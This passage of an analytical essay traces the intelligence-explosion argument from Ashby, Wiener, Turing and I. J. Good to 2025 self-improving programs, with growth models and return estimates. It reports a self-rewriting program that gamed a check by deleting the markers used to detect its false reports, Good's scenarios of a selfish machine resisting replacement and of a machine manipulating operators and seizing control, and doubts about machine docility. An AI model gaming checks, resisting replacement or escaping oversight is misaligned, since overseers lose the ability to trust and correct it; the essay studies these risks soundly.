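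Minsky praised Ashby's discussion of search but doubted the value of the principle behind the Homeostat, which seemed to him little more than "the property of a machine to search until something stops it". He also showed that a machine that can determine which of two attempts is better still needs some way to identify likely places to look for a better one, or its search will be no more efficient than trying everything.

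Faster computers do not remove this obstacle. Bremermann (1962), in *Optimization Through Evolution and Recombination*, conjectured that no computer could process more than 2 × 10⁴⁷ bits a second for each gram of its mass. A one-gram computer that reached this limit and needed only one bit for each sequence of chess moves would still take more than 10⁶⁴ years to go through the roughly 10¹²⁰ sequences. Bremermann concluded that speed alone would not solve the difficulties of proving theorems and recognising patterns.

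Ashby thus removed an objection in principle to claim (b), but a practical one remained. A machine can surpass its maker by searching, but to design a better machine, it needs good guesses about where to search. If those guesses come from its maker, the maker's knowledge limits how far the machine can go in a given time. To go further, it would have to get better at guessing as well as at checking, which is type II learning, and no machine of the 1950s could do that to any useful extent.

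### Wiener and Samuel on the purposes of machines

A machine that surpasses its maker in skill might still have only the aims its maker gave it. Ashby assumed this of his amplifier. He proposed to tell the machine to find a form of social organisation with fewer than 100,000 unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and an income of at least £500 a year for every family. The machine would then reject one state of the economy after another until all three conditions held. He did not discuss how it might affect things those conditions did not cover.

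Norbert Wiener argued in a Chicago lecture on 27 December 1959 that machines can go beyond some of their designers' limitations, and that this could make them both effective and dangerous. *Science* published the lecture the following May as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960). He started from games. A tic-tac-toe player can consider every possibility in advance because the game has a complete theory. Chess, checkers, war and business competition have no such theory, so a machine for any of them has to rely on incomplete judgments of what is good. It can also act so fast that people understand its strategy too late to stop it. Wiener compared this to the sorcerer's apprentice, who orders a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. He argued that if we cannot interfere with a machine after starting it, we had better be sure that the purpose we give it is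 the one we really want.

Samuel replied in *Science* in September 1960 with a short article he called a refutation. He held that a machine has no will and that, apart from malfunctions, it produces only what somebody has put into it. In his view, its apparent intentions are the programmer's own or are derived from them by rules the programmer has specified. He accepted that a program might one day modify those rules, or modify the way it modified them, and even that one machine might design and build another with greater abilities. But a machine could do none of this until somebody had told it how to proceed. He thought that anyone who believed a machine could develop a will of its own must either believe in magic or think the human will is an illusion.

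This repeats Lovelace's objection, though the man making it had written a program that could outplay him. His position was consistent because he separated skill from purpose. He accepted that all three kinds of self-improvement, and type II learning, were possible, and denied only that any of them would give the machine aims of its own.

But the danger Wiener described does not require a machine with aims of its own. The broom in the story of the sorcerer's apprentice has no will, and does exactly what the apprentice told it. Samuel's 1959 paper supports Wiener on this point. With one sign reversed, its checkers program would have played to lose as skilfully as it could, and without the fixed term for pieces, it could have satisfied its measure of success by counting the squares on the board. In both cases the intentions came from the programmer, as Samuel said they must, but the behaviour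 would not have been what he wanted. Samuel could correct such mistakes at leisure because nothing depended on a game of checkers, whereas Wiener was worried about machines whose mistakes people would not have time to correct.

Samuel's appeal to the human will is also a weak argument, because it identifies where he disagreed with those who thought of the brain as a kind of machine but does not show that they were wrong. Turing, Ashby and others who held this view already believed that human actions are mechanical in the relevant sense, and did not consider this a belief in magic.

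### Turing's talk of 1951

Turing went further than Wiener in "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory", a talk from about 1951. He thought that once machines had begun to think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". He therefore expected them to take control at some stage, as in Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon*, whose characters destroy their machines for fear they will evolve to rule them.

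He gave two reasons for this forecast. Machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. People lose most of what they have learned when they die, and each new generation must spend years at school, while a machine could keep learning. Both reasons imply steady accumulation, and neither involves a machine designing a better one. A machine that never died could also stop improving, as Samuel's program did when it ran out of useful features.

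Earlier in the talk, Turing described something closer to type II learning. The machine would record what it had done and how well each action had turned out, with indexes for looking up similar situations. Later in its education, it would also record parts of its own internal state, and so remember its earlier thoughts. It could then create new kinds of index based on patterns it had noticed in the old ones. Such a machine would be improving the way it learned from experience, and each new index might help it find the next. But Turing did not connect this idea with his forecast that machines would overtake us, and he gave no reason to think that the improvements would accelerate.

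### Two programs of 2025

The method that failed for Friedberg now works, mainly because the changes are no longer random. *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov et al., 2025) describes a Google DeepMind system in which large language models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the system builds on the better ones. The system found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The best method previously known for this case, based on work by Volker Strassen in 1969, needed 49. The researchers could not have ordered the computer to carry out the new procedure, because it was unknown until the system found it. They only needed to know how to test a procedure. If Lovelace's sentence means that we must already know the method, this result refutes it.

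The language models supply the good guesses that Ashby's argument left out. They learned to make these guesses from an enormous amount of code and text that people had written, so a defender of Lovelace could fairly say that the crucial ingredient still came from the machine's makers. But this origin does not limit the results to what people already knew, just as a mathematician's education does not limit her to her teachers' theorems.

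Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, applied the same approach to a program that writes software, and had it rewrite itself. In each round, the system chose an earlier version of the program from an archive, had it propose and make a change to its own code, and tested the new version on programming tasks. Over 80 rounds, the share of real software problems it solved in one standard test rose from 20 to 50 per cent. The changes included better tools for editing files and a procedure for trying several solutions and choosing among them. This is rewriting in the sense Friedberg intended, and the programming ability it improves affects the next round of rewriting. The program could not rewrite everything, however, because the underlying language model, the tests and the procedure that chose which versions to build on were fixed.

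The researchers also tried to use the system to fix a fault in which the program falsely reported running software tools. They detected these false reports using special markers in the program's output. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers, so the fault remained but the test could no longer detect it.

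## Good's argument for an explosion, 1958 to 1965

Good's argument is about what would happen if a machine could design its own successor, which no machine of the 1950s could do. He first made it in a lecture on 17 December 1958 at an IBM research laboratory in Yorktown Heights, New York. IBM had taken him on for a few weeks to advise on information retrieval and evaluate the perceptron, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*. Good told Banks (1996), in *A Conversation with I. J. Good*, that nobody had evaluated the perceptron before him.

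IBM printed the lecture on 2 June 1959 as "Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata". Nearly all of its 17 pages are about the brain and how closely the builder of a thinking machine should copy it. Good listed 15 facts about the brain and mind that might matter, from the vast number of nerve cells to the fact that people can be psychoanalysed. A colleague had suggested starting with animals that have very few nerve cells, and Good said he was "rather shaken" by the idea of a large steel lobster wandering about Westchester County. Good was inclined to copy the apparently random wiring between neighbouring cells, because a large enough random network would contain every circuit anyone might later need, while a planned one might leave some out.

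The argument for an explosion takes up the last two paragraphs, about 175 words. Good supposed that someone designs a machine that is "good enough", at a cost of, say, $100,000,000 (roughly $1.1 billion in today's money, and a thousand times the grant Rosenblatt had won for further work on the perceptron). People can then have it design an even better machine. At this point, Good wrote, an "explosion" will clearly occur. Machines will take over all the problems of science and technology, and nobody will need to work.

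Good thought such an explosion could lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, depending on "how the problem is handled by the machines". He said the important thing would be to give them the aim of serving human beings. The outcome can depend on the machines and still be under their builders' control only if the aim the builders choose survives every later redesign, and Good did not say how anyone could ensure that.

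In the final paragraph he argued that the change would be sudden. He thought a mechanical brain would probably not be really useful until it was close to the critical size, so the transition from having no very good machine to having a great many extremely good ones would be very short. He therefore considered it especially important to simulate intelligence on general-purpose computers, because that work would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt.

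The idea may be older than the lecture. When Good repeated it in 1962, he cited in a note both the IBM text and a page of the *Journal of the Royal Statistical Society* for 1951.

### The argument in five premises

Good did not number his premises, but one can reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Someone will build a machine that is good enough.
2. Designing machines is one of the things this machine does well.
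3. It will be set to that task.
4. Each design makes the next one easier to reach.
5. Machines are of little use until they are near the critical size, so the transition is short.

Premises 1 to 4 are meant to show that there will be an explosion. Premise 5 is about how much warning people will get, and the explosion could happen even if it is false. Good never stated premise 4, but if it is false, the chain of designs could slow down and stop after a few steps.

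### Will anyone build a good enough machine?

In 1958 Good thought it more likely than not that a really useful artificial brain would be built within 100 years. His main reason for doubt was the size of the human cortex, which he took to have about five billion nerve cells. But he expected electronic parts to be perhaps a million times as fast as nerve cells within ten years. Evolution took a very long time to produce the brain, but evolution is blind and wasteful, while engineers can choose what to try next.

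He described a route to the machine in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter in a 1962 anthology he edited. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but only about a million of those years were spent in human form. Good therefore concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the potential of an ordinary baby would then cost many times more, but one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. People could educate this machine, teach it how it was made, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

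How long evolution took over a step is a poor guide to how hard engineers will find it. Machines wrote essays and proved theorems before any robot could run about like a lizard. But the last stage of Good's route, from ordinary human ability to exceptional ability, is more plausible than the first. Newton's brain had much the same structure as anyone else's, so that stage may need only modest changes to the machine.

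Good also considered whether machine intelligence had a ceiling. He suggested that a brain with too many nerve cells might be impossible to organise and become "mentally unbalanced", just as a company or a country can be too large. But he thought there were better explanations for the limits of human intelligence. For instance, the human head may already be about as large as it can be without making people top-heavy, a limit that would not apply to a machine. He thought it "odds on" that there was no ceiling. If there was one, he hoped that specially bred men and women might find a way to remove it.

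In a bracketed note, an editor of the anthology raised a different objection, that some scientific problems might be so hard that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time to make progress on them. The editor's example, psychical research, was unfortunate, but the general point is a fair reply to Good's claim that machines would take over all the problems of science. If solving a problem depends on a slow experiment, a more intelligent experimenter still has to wait for the result.

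Whether premise 1 has come true depends on what "good enough" means. In 1959 Good gave no test for it apart from the explosion that was supposed to follow. If it means good enough to find real improvements in programs, including the machine's own, AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine met the standard in 2025. If it means good enough to produce a complete and better successor without human help, no machine had met it by late 2026.

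### From better than people to better than itself

In the 1959 text, Good assumed that a sufficiently capable machine would be good at designing machines, but a machine might excel at chess and be hopeless at engineering. In 1965 he dealt with this by defining an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so an ultraintelligent machine is better at it than any person.

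Good then concluded that an ultraintelligent machine could design "even better machines". He left out the reasoning, which is presumably that people designed the ultraintelligent machine, so a better designer than people could design a better one.

This reasoning has a gap, because the definition compares the machine with any one person, and no one person would have built it. A machine could surpass every engineer individually and still be a worse designer than the thousands of engineers who made it, with their factories and decades of trial and error. Many machines working together might match them. Good wrote in 1962 that machines would have an advantage over human committees, whose members have to communicate through speech, which is slow. But the explosion would then depend on how many machines people could afford to run, which Good does not mention in his argument.

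The 1965 definition also makes premise 1 harder to satisfy, because it requires a machine far better than everyone at everything, while the 1959 version required only a machine good enough to design a better one. A machine that designed excellent computers but wrote poor poetry would not be ultraintelligent, although it could start the process just as well. The 1959 version is less precise, but it is the stronger argument because it assumes less.

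### The selfish machine

Good raised a doubt about his own argument in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine "might not wish to replace itself by designing a much better one". He answered that the machine could improve itself instead, for example by becoming larger. In 1965 he mentioned a science fiction story in which a machine refused to design a better one because it did not want to lose its job. He again replied that the machine could gradually improve itself, by acquiring new equipment, until it was beyond recognition.

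This answer works for a machine whose only goal is to continue existing. It works less well for a machine with other goals, which might refuse upgrades as well as replacement, because a series of upgrades could change those goals as thoroughly as replacement would.

The answer also creates a problem of control, because the machine is assumed to be selfish and Good proposed to let it grow. He wanted a single machine in the end, with the United Nations in charge of it, because several machines might come into conflict. He did not explain how the United Nations would control a selfish machine much more intelligent than UN officials.

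People could also decide not to give a machine the task. Good did not discuss this possibility in any of the three texts, and so far the omission has mattered little. By 2026 the leading AI companies were using their models to write most of their code and to do a growing share of the research behind later models, because this saves time and their competitors do it too. Premise 3 is now the least doubtful of the five, although people still choose the goals and do much of the work.

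### How short is the transition?

The comparison with a chain reaction supports premise 5 less than Good supposed, although he knew the mathematics. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Jack Good* lists his 1949 paper on the number of individuals in a cascade process, in which each individual produces a random number of successors. A mechanical brain below the critical size, like a subcritical mind, might still be very useful as long as people kept supplying it with problems and ideas.

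A note in the 1962 chapter contains a better argument. R. A. Fairthorne had privately pointed out to Good that experiments on artificial neural networks might be very misleading if the networks had too few components. Engineers see a similar "scale effect" in small models of machines, which can behave differently from full-sized machines. If Fairthorne was right, researchers could work for years on small networks with poor results, then suddenly get good ones when they could afford a larger network.

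By then Good had in effect given up premise 5. He wrote that his expectations might be wrong and that people might have to be satisfied with machines that were "merely fantastically useful" for finding information and other work that needs a large memory and only a little intelligence. Although not capable enough to start an explosion, these machines would almost certainly transform scientific research and trading. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people.

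His description fits much of what happened later. Software for search and translation was in everyday use long before anyone thought it could design its successor, and by 2026 more than a billion people were using AI systems. Premise 5 is therefore false as a general claim about mechanical brains. The transition has lasted years even counting only from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, and decades if narrower programs are included.

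Two parts of Good's reasoning have held up better. As Fairthorne's warning would suggest, small neural networks were almost useless for general conversation, but much larger ones of broadly similar design were useful. Once good machines existed, they also became numerous very quickly, because a company can run the same program on as many computers as it can pay for.

A sudden change at the end is also still possible if premise 5 fails. Machines might become useful slowly and then move quickly from human ability to far beyond it. In 1965 Good gave a separate reason to expect this. B. V. Bowden had said on British television in August 1962 that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that such a machine would be uneconomical, but he thought it "fairly probable" that, if people could build one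 at all, they could build an ultraintelligent one for twice the money.

Good did not justify the factor of two. The idea resembles his remark about the baby Newton, but Newton was human, so his example shows nothing about the cost of going far beyond him. If Good was thinking of simply adding more artificial nerve cells, that fits awkwardly with an estimate he reported in the same paper, that a whale's brain has about three times as many nerve cells as a human one. Good added, "Perhaps some whales are ultraintelligent!"

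In 1958 Good had advised lengthening the transition by simulating intelligence on general-purpose computers. This makes sense only if the simulations produce something useful before machines reach the critical size, so he was hoping that premise 5 would prove wrong, or at least that researchers could make it wrong. He was right in that the large neural networks of the 2020s are programs that run on programmable computers, and people have had several years to get used to them.

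### How the wording changed

The best-known version of the argument is Good's 1965 paper. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and amended it slightly in May 1964. The paper differs from the earlier texts in several ways.

| | 1959 | 1962 | 1965 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine that starts the process | a machine that is "good enough" | a machine with the potential of a baby Newton or better, once educated | an "ultraintelligent machine", which far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity |
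| What follows | an "explosion" | "an explosive development in science" | an "intelligence explosion" |
| Good's confidence that it follows | "clearly" | "unquestionably" | "unquestionably" |
| "Last invention" | not mentioned | not mentioned | the last that man "need ever make" |
| Safety | give machines the aim of serving human beings | machines "properly 'motivated'", and in the end a single one under the United Nations | a machine "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control" |

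Good's word "unquestionably" was more reasonable in 1962 than in 1965. In a note to the 1962 chapter, he defined "explosive" as far faster than had ever occurred before in any science. Progress at that speed doesn't require a runaway process. If people built one machine with Newton's ability and ran thousands of copies day and night, science might well advance at record speed, even if no machine ever designed a better one. The 1962 conclusion therefore doesn't depend on premise 4.

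In 1965 Good described the explosion as one of intelligence, which would leave human intelligence "far behind". If that means a continuing rise, and not just the gap that already exists by definition, the argument needs premise 4, because each generation of machines has to produce a better one. Good still used the word "unquestionably" for this much stronger conclusion, but he added no argument for it.

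Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the "last invention" that people would *need* to make, which leaves room for them to keep inventing for pleasure. His claim depends on the machines being willing to supply whatever people need, so he added the condition that the first one must be docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

Barrat notes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. They thereby imply that building the machine is enough, when Good made the benefit depend on something that nobody knew how to guarantee. Barrat takes the condition to mean that Good did not expect people to work out for themselves how to control the machine, and this reading seems right.

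Good himself was one of the first to leave out the condition that the machine be docile. In the conclusions to the same paper, about 45 pages later, he wrote that the machine would be the last invention man need make because it would lead to an intelligence explosion.

The condition that the machine be docile also offers limited reassurance, because people could trust its advice on how to control it only if it was already on their side. If it was not, it could give them advice that left it free to do as it liked, and they probably couldn't tell, since it would be far more intelligent than they were. The first machine's docility also wouldn't guarantee that the machines it designed would be docile. In 1959 Good had left people to choose the aim, but by 1965 he was relying on the machine for instructions, and someone still had to make it docile beforehand.

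### Good's forecasts

In December 1958 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", or about 13 to 30 years, which gives a range of 1972 to 1988. Companies used expert systems in the 1980s, but these programs, which applied rules written by people to narrow jobs such as choosing the parts for a computer order, hardly qualify as artificial brains. If the chatbots that appeared in late 2022 are the first to qualify, the wait was 64 years, more than three times his central estimate.

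He gave his margin as a factor of 1.5, so we can measure his error the same way. Multiplying his guess of 20 by 1.5 once gives 30, twice gives 45 and three times gives 67.5, so the true figure was almost three margins away.

The forecast was conditional. Good meant that an artificial brain would take 20 years if anyone built one within 100 years, which he considered more likely than not. If he put the chance of that at 60 per cent, and the chance that the date would then fall within his range at two in three, he would have given the years from 1972 to 1988 only a 40 per cent chance. The range was too narrow, but he was less confident about it than a forecast of 20 years would imply. His looser prediction, an artificial brain by 2058, seems to have come true decades early.

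In 1962 Good guessed that "all this" would come to pass in 1978. This matched the central estimate he had made in 1958, but the date now applied to the whole explosion, including a machine that designs its successor. By 1965 he was more cautious, writing that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, and the systems of 2026 do not meet his definition either, because the best of them surpass most people at many kinds of intellectual work but still make mistakes on some tasks that almost everyone finds easy.

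All of Good's dates were too early, and some of his expectations about hardware were too optimistic as well. Together these errors are stronger evidence against him as a forecaster than a single failed forecast at slightly better than even odds would be. The IEEE Computer Society quotes his 1962 speculation that computers would run at ten billion pulses a second by 1978. The Cray-1, the leading supercomputer of the late 1970s, ran at 80 million. In 1965 he was sure that large computers would reach one billion by 1980, but ordinary processors did not get there until about 2000. He had made the opposite mistake in the 1940s when, as he told Banks, he thought one computer would be enough for all the calculations in the British Isles.

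Good was much better at predicting what the machine would be like. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network with many parts working at once. People would train it partly by positive and negative reinforcement, and it would be very good with language. In 1962 he thought that nearly perfect machine translation would require a deep analysis of meaning. By 1965 he believed that a neural network might learn meanings much as a child does, so its builders would not have to solve all the problems of semantics first. Apart from the tiny radio transmitters he suggested for connecting the artificial neurons, this is a fair outline of the language models of the 2020s.

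### From "survival" to "extinction"

Good began the 1965 paper by claiming that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He gave little argument for this beyond the hope that such machines could solve the problems created by "microbes and men", as well as any the machines themselves created. Someone had estimated that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and Good suggested that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, or a "megakeynes". On these figures, even one chance in 100 million of success would be worth £1 billion, ten times the £100 million that he thought anyone was likely to put up.

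But Good added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. This undermines the calculation, because if the machine could be as harmful as it could be valuable, the same multiplication gives an equally strong reason not to build it.

His later writing gave more space to the dangers. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, still expected an ultraintelligent machine within a few decades, and proposed an association to deal with the risks. In an extract included in lukeprog's (2012) timeline in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Good explains why being ready to switch off the power might not be enough. The machine could recommend that its operators be well-paid older men who were not worried about losing their jobs. Later it could replace them with robots and have its opponents ridiculed, imprisoned or even executed. He concluded that people must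 keep an eye on the machines' motivation, as they should with politicians.

Good was also surprisingly calm about the worst case. If machines without consciousness replaced humanity, he wrote, their society would be complex but pointless, since nobody would be there to take an interest in it. He valued such a world at zero, and valued many human societies at less than zero because a few people had lived in luxury and most in misery.

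By 1998 Good suspected that he had been wrong about survival. That year the IEEE Computer Society gave him its Computer Pioneer Award, and he wrote a biographical note in the third person. In it he recalls the opening sentence of the 1965 paper, which he describes as his words during the Cold War, and says that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Nobody read the note aloud at the ceremony, but Barrat got a copy from Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and friend for about 30 years, and quotes it at length.

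There is little reason to doubt that Good wrote the note, because Barrat quotes it directly and explains how he got it. Barrat does make mistakes about dates, such as placing IBM's request to evaluate the perceptron in 1960, after the lecture was already in print. Good chose the cautious word "suspects" and gave only a political reason for the change. In 1962 he had imagined that if America and Russia built the first two machines, the machines would meet at a summit conference and decide to unite, which might lead to world government. By 1998 he no longer expected rivalry between countries to end so well.

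Virginia Tech, where Good had worked since 1967, reissued part of the 1965 paper as a technical report in 2005. Good's opening sentence still contains the word "survival", probably because the report is a reprint. The wording is not evidence that he had changed his mind again.

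## Whether self-improvement must speed up

Machines could keep designing better machines forever without causing anything like an explosion. Good's argument also relies on the unstated premise that each design makes the next one easier to reach. Whether that premise holds depends on how long each step takes.

### Speed against difficulty

Suppose the first redesign takes one year. Each new machine does design work *s* times as fast as its predecessor, but the easiest improvements are made first, so each redesign takes *d* times as much work as the one before. The second redesign then takes *d*/*s* years, the third takes (*d*/*s*)² years, and so on. If *d*/*s* is below 1, infinitely many redesigns take only 1/(1 − *d*/*s*) years in total. In the table, every machine is twice as fast as its predecessor (*s* = 2).

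| Growth in difficulty (*d*) | *d*/*s* | First four redesigns (years) | Ten redesigns | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 1, 0.75, 0.56, 0.42 | 3.8 years | endless redesigns within 4 years |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 10 years | speed doubles every year |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1, 1.5, 2.25, 3.38 | 113 years | each doubling takes longer than the last |

Every row meets Good's stated condition, that each machine designs a better one. Yet with *d* = 3, the tenth redesign alone takes 38 years. With *d* = 1.5, the work also gets harder at every step, but the explosion still happens because the designers' speed grows faster than the difficulty. Critics and supporters of Good therefore need to compare *d* with *s*, because it isn't enough to show that progress gets harder or that machines get better.

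The *s* in this example has to mean useful design work, not just raw speed. Adapting a remark of Vinge's, the computer scientist Walsh (2016) argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* that a dog that thinks faster is still unlikely to play chess.

The gains can also shrink. Walsh considers a machine in which each improvement is half the size of the one before, and concludes that its intelligence will never more than double. This is right if the first improvement is 50 per cent, because the gains then add up to 100 per cent. Such a machine could go through infinitely many redesigns in four years and end up only twice as intelligent as it started.

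### The growth equation

If improvements are small and frequent, it is easier to treat growth as continuous. Let *I* be the machine's ability and *t* the time in years. The usual equation is

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*^*r*

The left-hand side is the speed at which ability grows. The constant *c* sets the overall pace, and the exponent *r* describes how strongly ability feeds back into its own growth. If the machine starts with ability *I*₀, there are three kinds of solution:

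- **If *r* is below 1,** *I* = [*I*₀^(1−*r*) + (1 − *r*)*ct*]^(1/(1−*r*)). Ability keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last.
- **If *r* equals 1,** *I* = *I*₀*e*^(*ct*). This is exponential growth, with a constant doubling time.
- **If *r* is above 1,** *I* = *I*₀/[1 − (*r* − 1)*cI*₀^(*r*−1)*t*]^(1/(*r*−1)). The bracket reaches zero, and ability becomes infinite, at the date

*t* = 1/[(*r* − 1)*cI*₀^(*r*−1)]

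With *I*₀ = 1, *c* = 0.05 and *r* = 2, the blow-up is 20 years away. With *r* = 1.1 it is 200 years away, and with *r* = 1.01 it is 2,000. An exponent just above 1 therefore guarantees a blow-up in the model, but so far in the future that something else would almost certainly interrupt the growth first.

The equation and the table describe the same process, with *r* = 2 − (log *d*)/(log *s*). The three rows correspond to exponents of about 1.42, 1 and 0.42. For the first row, if *c* makes the first doubling take one year, the equation gives a blow-up after four years, as the series does.

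### Chalmers's proportionality thesis

The philosopher David Chalmers stated Good's missing premise explicitly in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). His proportionality thesis holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If people can build a machine 10 per cent more intelligent than themselves, that machine can build one 10 per cent more intelligent than itself, and so on.

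The thesis rules out Walsh's case of shrinking gains, but it doesn't limit how long the steps take. All three rows of the table satisfy it, including the one that takes 113 years. A supporter of an explosion has to argue separately that the steps don't become slower.

In support of the thesis, Chalmers noted that fairly small differences between people seem to lead to very large differences in what they design. Turing, for example, helped to invent the computer, while the average person invents nothing comparable. The example is suggestive, but Turing drew on other people's mathematics and engineering, and we can't infer from the computer's invention how hard it was to improve later.

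Walsh also objects to Chalmers's claim that if people produce human-level AI by machine learning, they will probably soon be able to improve the learning algorithm. Walsh thinks this confuses the ability to do a task with the ability to get better at it. Deep learning had made computers much better at recognising speech, but those systems had not improved deep learning itself; people had done that, with difficulty. People also find it much easier to learn a particular task than to learn how to learn, and IQ scores have risen only slowly over the last century.

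Good drew the same distinction, between ordinary learning and learning of type II, and Walsh was right about the systems of 2016. Programs such as the Darwin Gödel Machine have since shown that skill at programming can help a program improve its own code. Walsh's distinction still matters because a machine's skill at research, the only skill that belongs in the equation, can grow at a very different rate from its skill at ordinary tasks.

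### The choice of scale

Walsh also points out that exponential growth in intelligence "depends entirely on the scale". On a logarithmic scale, exponential growth becomes steady progress in equal steps, as with Price's counts of papers, and nobody has shown which scale is right for intelligence. If a machine scored 20 on a test in 2014 and 40 in 2015, whether its intelligence had doubled or risen by one more step would depend on how the scoring was designed.

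The problem has become a practical one. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, discussed a measure called pretraining loss. It describes how well a language model predicts or compresses text before the second stage of training, in which it learns by reinforcement to write code, solve problems and so on. Kaplan compared it with the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on his post, gives these figures for four OpenAI models:

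| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | AECI (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, loss barely improved, but the index score rose 22 points. GPT-4.5 had the best loss of the four but ranked third on the index. Someone who plotted the wrong measure could miss an acceleration or see one where there was none.

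The objection is strongest against exponential growth, which a logarithm turns into a straight line, and weaker against a blow-up. The function 1/(1 − *t*) goes to infinity as *t* approaches 1, and so does its logarithm, though the logarithm grows much more slowly. When the function has reached 1,000, its natural logarithm is only 6.9. A scale with a maximum, such as the percentage of correct answers in a test, cannot show the blow-up at all.

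Chalmers had anticipated part of this difficulty. He argued that we do not need a general measure of intelligence if some capacity amplifies itself and correlates with other abilities we care about. A capacity amplifies itself if increasing it brings a proportionate or greater increase in the ability to create systems with still more of it. For AI research, we can use a quantity with natural units, such as the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard, where a fall from 100 units to 50 is a halving whichever unit is used.

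Notes from the Circus' *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity* objects more radically that nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence is a quantity at all. It criticizes a remark by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that a model's intelligence is roughly the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. The essay may be right about intelligence, but the cost of training can still halve in less and less time even if the word "intelligence" has no single meaning.

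### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The philosopher David Thorstad argues at length against an intelligence explosion in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024). Two of his objections are that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, and that a process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part. He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to hardware, since exponential growth in computing power has often brought much slower gains in performance.

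Economists have measured the first effect. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues, found that doubling computer chip density about every two years took roughly 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s. This seems to support Thorstad.

But it supports him less than it appears to. Chip density doubled about 21 times in that period, so an 18-fold increase in effort means that each doubling took only about 14 per cent more research than the one before, which makes *d* in the table about 1.14. If every doubling had also made the researchers twice as fast, *d*/*s* would have been 0.57 and the doublings would have kept speeding up. That did not happen, because people were doing the research and denser chips did not make them think twice as fast.

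Walsh raises a version of the same objection, using what Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen called the complexity brake. Allen thought that a deeper understanding of natural systems such as the mind requires more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. If so, *d* could rise from step to step, and an explosion that began with *d* below *s* could stop later. This could happen in AI, and the history of chips doesn't rule it out.

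### Estimates of the returns

Forecasters also apply the method used in the chip calculation to AI software. Algorithmic efficiency rises as a given result requires less computing power. Forecasters compare its growth with the growth of research resources to calculate how many times efficiency doubles each time those resources double. For chips, the equivalent figure is about 5.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains how this ratio would determine what happens after AI has automated research on AI software, with the hardware held fixed. If the ratio is above 1, the feedback outweighs the diminishing returns and there is an explosion, while a ratio below 1 leads to what he calls a fizzle. Davidson writes the ratio as *r*, which is a different quantity from the exponent in the growth equation, although the threshold is 1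 for both. The advantage of the method is that it can use data from when people still do the research.

Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research organisation Forethought, estimated the ratio in 2025. Their central estimate was 1.2, in a range from 0.4 to 3.6. That estimate slightly favours an explosion, but the range is wide enough that neither outcome would be surprising.

The estimates vary widely partly because it isn't clear what to count as research input. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, report that algorithms were making training about 3 times as efficient each year (1.58 doublings), and that the computing power of the largest training runs had grown about 4.5 times a year since 2010 (2.17 doublings). If research consists of running experiments, and the computing power for experiments has grown as fast as that for training, the ratio is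 1.58/2.17 = 0.73. This is below 1, so progress slows down. If research instead consists of people thinking, and the number of researchers has grown by half each year (0.58 doublings), the ratio is about 2.7, and progress speeds up. The growth in staff is only an assumption, but the example shows that the choice of input can determine whether the ratio is above or below 1.

The efficiency data can overstate the gains from software alone, because some new algorithms help much more in large training runs than in small ones. Suppose that a company trains a model in 2025 with 10²⁵ operations and a better one in 2026 with 3 × 10²⁵. The old algorithms would have needed 10²⁶ operations to match the new model, so efficiency seems to have improved by a factor of 3.3. But part of that gain came from the larger scale. With only 10²⁵ operations, the new algorithms might produce a model that the old ones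 could match with 2.5 × 10²⁵, a gain of only 2.5 times. The second figure is the relevant one for an explosion driven by software alone, because computing power would hardly grow.

Davidson invented these numbers to illustrate the method, and he thinks the real bias is small because companies probably measure their progress every few months, too short a time for their computing power to grow much. In his example, though, going from 3.3 to 2.5 lowers the growth rate, measured in doublings, by about a quarter, which would be enough to turn a ratio of 1.2 into 0.9.

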